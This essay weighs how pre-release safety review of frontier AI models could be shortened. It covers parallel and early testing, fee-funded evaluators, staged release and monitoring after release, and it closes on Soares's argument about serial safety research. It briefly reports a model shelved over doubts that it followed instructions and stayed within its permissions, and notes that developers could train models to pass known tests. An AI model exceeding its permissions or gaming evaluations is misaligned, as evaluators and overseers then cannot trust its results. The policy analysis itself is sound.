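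Political control is harder to avoid. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026. He proposes that an independent board write safety standards and outside auditors check compliance, as in accounting. Auditors can expose a failure, but they cannot stop a release unless a law or a customer requires developers to act on their findings.

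In July 2026 the White House's outgoing AI adviser ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Congress has since moved towards licensing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would also require approval before any release of an advanced model.

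The history of drug law suggests that AI developers could wait much longer if they need a regulator's approval than if approval is automatic unless the regulator objects. The average wait for drug approval almost quadrupled after the 1962 amendments ended automatic approval, although the FDA also had much more evidence to read. If Congress requires approval for AI systems, the wait will depend largely on the number of reviewers.

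### Fourteen weeks or five

Suppose a developer has to put a new model through three sets of tests. The computer security tests take three weeks, and the tests for biology and loss of human control take four weeks each. Staff then need two weeks to fix the problems found, and a regulator needs one week to decide. If one team runs all the tests in order, the model is released 14 weeks after training ends. Using three teams at once cuts testing from 11 weeks to four, so the model can be released after seven weeks.

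The developer could also start testing three weeks before training ends, on a nearly finished model. Only one week of the first tests would remain after training. The developer would need an extra week to retest the final model, and the release would come after five weeks.

| Weeks after training ends | First tests | Fixes | Retest | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test after another | 11 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
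| All tests together | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Together, starting three weeks early | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

A fourteen-week delay is 64% of the 22 weeks between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, and a five-week delay is 23%. When the tests run at the same time, speeding up only one of them doesn't shorten the delay. The security tests already have a week to spare, and if the biology tests took three weeks, the control tests would still take four.

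The extra cost of starting early depends on whether the developer can bring in outside test teams only when needed. The first tests take 11 team-weeks in every version, and the retest adds three, so a developer that can do this pays for three extra team-weeks. A developer that employs three teams all the time, where one would have been enough, pays for another 44 team-weeks over the 22 weeks between releases. At an invented price of $200,000 per team-week, the extra cost is $0.6 million with outside teams and $8.8 million with permanent ones. Both are far less than the $0.8 billion that firm A lost by delaying alone for a month in the invented race.

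Starting early also adds risk, because the developer runs the first tests on a model it will never release. Suppose the last three weeks of training have a 5% chance of creating a dangerous ability, and the fixes have a 2% chance of causing a new problem. If the one-week retest catches 60% of problems, compared with 90% for the full tests, the chance that a new problem reaches the public is 40% of 7%, or 2.8%.

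If the developer instead waits for training to end, runs the full tests and then retests, it needs eight weeks and the chance falls to 1.0%. Starting early therefore saves three weeks but adds 1.8 percentage points of risk. The risk on the seven-week schedule is 2.5%, only slightly lower than the 2.8% on the five-week schedule, because nobody checks the model after the fixes.

Retests can also fail. If three in ten do, further rounds of fixes and retests add an average of 1.3 weeks. Some problems will take much longer than two weeks to fix. In autumn 2026, OpenAI shelved its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether it followed instructions and stayed within its permissions, according to the Chinese news report *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (凤凰网, 2026).

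Vaccine makers in 2020 overlapped their trials but still checked the first results before starting the large ones, which provides some support for testing early. Early testing becomes corner-cutting if a developer has already promised a launch date and shortens the retest to meet it. Extra teams also cannot replace long experience with one model, since a GPT-4 tester said some dangerous abilities came to light only after two months.

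Outside testers can get access early enough to help shorten a delay. Gadinis reports that in spring 2026 four laboratories gave METR, an independent evaluator, a month of access to unreleased models. The White House framework, however, favours late access.

### What each method takes off the critical path

Other methods can shorten the five weeks further, or make some of the testing unnecessary before release. Each has its own cost:

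| Method | What no longer holds up the release | What it costs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Testing during training | Most of the first tests | A retest of the final model |
| Early contact with evaluators | Disputes about what to test, and repeated tests | Staff time, some of it on models that never reach the public |
| Rolling submission | Reading the parts that are ready early | Rereading whatever changes |
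| Evaluators paid for by fees | Queues for a review | Fees, and some idle staff |
| Reuse of evidence | Full tests of minor updates | Records of every change and a short check |
| Staged release | Trusted users' wait for full public release | Vetting users and running a separate service |
| Monitoring after release | Tests that need very many users or long use | Permanent monitoring and staff who can act on it |
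| Common delay | Nothing, but rivals wait too | Enforcement, and later access for every user |

### Earlier contact and earlier reading

A developer is less likely to have to repeat tests if it agrees on them with its evaluators before training ends. The FDA's first refusals and the results for breakthrough designation both suggest that early advice saves drugmakers some time. OpenAI talked with officials about GPT-5.6 when the model was nearly ready for customers, so any resulting changes could delay the launch.

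Companies could contact the government before training begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first notify the government of large training runs and later submit a safety case, a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe. Companies already plan these runs at length, so they could write most of the safety case during the planning. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) would require the safety case for release before development begins. Nobody can know at that point what the finished model will be able to do, so an early safety case can settle which tests and security measures to use but cannot replace the test results.

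Early contact can also help a developer pass the tests without making the model safer, because staff who know the questions can train the model to answer them. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a body that would test the most capable models and eventually write tests that the laboratories have not seen. Evaluators who have spent months advising a company may also become reluctant to fail its model, which is a reason to have different people make the decision.

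Rolling submission saves time by letting evaluators start reading before the submission is complete. A developer could send its security plan and the tests of its filters weeks before the results for the final model, much as drugmakers send parts of an application early under fast track. The saving would be small if the decision takes only a week. For example, if evaluators spend three of five working days on documents that could have come earlier, early submission would save the developer three days.

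Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, so evaluators can already read a developer's general rules before a particular model arrives. The danger of reading material early is that reviewers may accept an incomplete file because most of it came on time. The review of Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill raised the same worry.

### Paying for evaluators and reusing their work

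Drugmakers got faster reviews at a low price by paying user fees, and Hassabis wants a similar exchange for AI. The testing body he proposes would be funded mostly by the industry and hire enough experts to review models in the 30 days before release. He modelled it on FINRA, the body that oversees US stockbrokers, and the Trump administration has considered a regulator of the same type, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

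Developers could keep to the schedule for less money if they shared evaluators. Three developers that each released a model every 22 weeks would need about 99 team-weeks of testing a year, and three shared teams could supply 156. But rivals often release at nearly the same time, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in November 2026. If two developers each wanted three teams in the same month, they would need six teams between them, or one developer would have to wait and the order of the queue could decide which reached the market first.

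Fees can also give companies influence over their reviewers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares fee-funded review to credit ratings before 2008, when rating agencies were paid by the firms whose debt they rated. It recommends that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not fund the work of defining what counts as safe. The AI Now Institute has a similar worry about the FDA, which has to account for its budget to the companies that pay the fees.

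AI companies test their own models or choose who tests them. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, which brings in more people but still lets the companies choose them. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes an independent organisation to fund and accredit evaluators. If that organisation also assigned the evaluators, developers could pay for the work without choosing who does it.

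Even with enough money, a new AI evaluation body could take years to train its staff. The Council on Foreign Relations calls people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way the scarcest resource, and most of them work for private companies. Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, though AI has far fewer developers to examine. A strict deadline while staff are still training would invite the rushed decisions that Carpenter found at the FDA, so the review clock should stop when evaluators find a serious problem.

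Evaluators would have less work if they could reuse earlier results, as vaccine makers did with their platforms in 2020. If a developer changes only a filter, evaluators can test the filter and keep their results on the model's other abilities. This approach could suit Anthropic's August 2026 update of Fable 5's biology filter.

The evidence is weaker when the model itself has changed, because even modest extra training can alter its behaviour. A short set of standard tests could show whether it has changed enough to need a full review. Evaluators should compare it with the last version they tested fully, because small changes can add up. Suppose each update were compared only with the one before, and needed no full review if it raised a danger score by less than 5%. A developer could then make ten updates of 4% each and raise the score by 48% without a full review. Evaluators could also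 run the full tests on a random sample of minor updates to check that the short tests do not miss much.

### Trusted users first, and duties after release

A staged release lets some people use a model while the developer continues to test it. Anthropic released Mythos this way and, according to Gadinis, widened access in July 2026 after the government agreed.

Drug trials also expose people in stages, but they can miss harms to the kinds of people they exclude, as the COVID-19 vaccine trials missed severe allergic reactions. Trusted partners who get early access to a model are similarly unlike the people most likely to misuse it. If one user in 100,000 would use the model to cause serious harm, a group of 1,000 ordinary users has only a 1% chance of including such a person, and vetting lowers that chance further. A few months of use by partners without incident is therefore better evidence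 about accidents than about misuse.

In a staged release, a developer could keep adding partners until the model is effectively public, without finishing the remaining tests. A fixed limit on the number of users at each stage would prevent this. It would also stop the developer from selling early access to its largest customers and calling it a safety measure.

Monitoring after release suits harms that no test of reasonable size could find, but drug companies often finish such work late. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI regulator could go further than the 2022 rules on confirmatory trials by letting permission lapse on a set date unless the developer delivers the promised results.

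California already requires large developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and New York and Illinois have also passed incident-reporting laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These reports help officials respond to harm, but they don't replace a test that the developer put off. If nothing makes a company run the tests it postpones until after release, it can use monitoring as an excuse to skip the awkward ones.

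Developers have one advantage over drugmakers. If a model runs on their own computers, they can switch it off within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. But nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, so developers have to test open models before release.

### When every developer waits

Each company loses much less from the remaining weeks of delay if its competitors must also wait, as in the hypothetical race between A and B, though the delay is no shorter. Drug law already imposes a common delay. Hassabis would apply his test to every frontier model on the US market, open or closed and from any country. The body he proposes could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough.

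The current US review is much narrower. It is voluntary and exempts open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). Each exemption adds a competitor that can release without waiting, which puts more pressure on the companies that do wait. Exempting weak models reduces safety only slightly, but exempting models only a few months behind the best could undo much of the benefit.

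A review period shared by all developers can also become a maximum. If everyone expects a decision after 30 days, officials who need 40 will feel the same pressure that FDA reviewers felt near their deadlines. An AI regulator would therefore need the power to extend its deadline, as the FDA can. It would have to use that power openly, because if one developer waited 40 days and its rival waited 30, the first would still face 10 days of unilateral delay.

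### Research that needs years

These methods shorten checks that people already know how to carry out. But Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the slowest part of AI safety is research that extra people cannot speed up. In his hypothetical example, a project needs 1,000 person-years of work before anyone can safely build an AI as capable as people. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, no matter how many people work on them.

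With enough staff, the 900 person-years of divisible work take five years. The project still takes 25, so the divisible work could be delayed by 20 years without delaying the project. If such an AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it forward by two years makes the project fail, even if it also completes all the divisible work. Soares therefore rejects the common argument that research to make AI more capable is justified because it helps safety research even more. He thinks it mostly helps with work that was not causing the delay.

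He expects that studying the behaviour of existing models can largely be divided among many people, because thousands can observe the models at once, but that building a theory of how minds pursue goals is much harder to divide. He compares building such a theory to developing general relativity, which he thinks needed someone to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. He adds that a field sometimes advances only after a new generation has learned the old ideas well enough to see what is wrong with them.

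Soares offers the numbers as a simplification, and nobody has measured how much safety research is serial. Whether more researchers would shorten the delay also depends on why a piece of the work takes 25 years. If it takes that long to learn and rebuild the subject, ten groups will need 25 years, just as one would. But if a group is waiting for a lucky idea that is equally likely to come at any moment, and the average wait is 25 years, ten independent groups can expect the first success after two and a half years. Many theoretical problems probably involve both, so adding researchers would help, but ten times as many would not make the work ten times faster.

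Automated research might relax the limit further. If AI systems could do the same thinking ten times as fast as people, 25 years of that work would take two and a half years. Each copy of a system could start with everything the original had learned, so the field would not have to wait for a new generation of students. Some steps would still take as long as before. If five of the 25 years were spent on experiments that nobody could speed up, the total would be seven years.

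Faster research would also bring dangerous AI closer. If everything ran ten times as fast, the 26 years in Soares's example would become 2.6, the 25 years of safety research would become 2.5, and the spare time would shrink from a year to about five weeks. Automation relaxes his limit only if it speeds up safety research more than capabilities work. That could happen if developers gave safety a larger share of their automated researchers or jointly slowed capabilities work.

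People would also have to decide whether to trust the results. They can check some answers quickly, such as a proof that a computer can verify. A theory of how to keep a very capable AI under control is harder to check, because even a correct proof may rest on assumptions that do not fit the real system. If an AI finds such a theory in a week and people need five years to test its assumptions, testing accounts for almost all of the delay.
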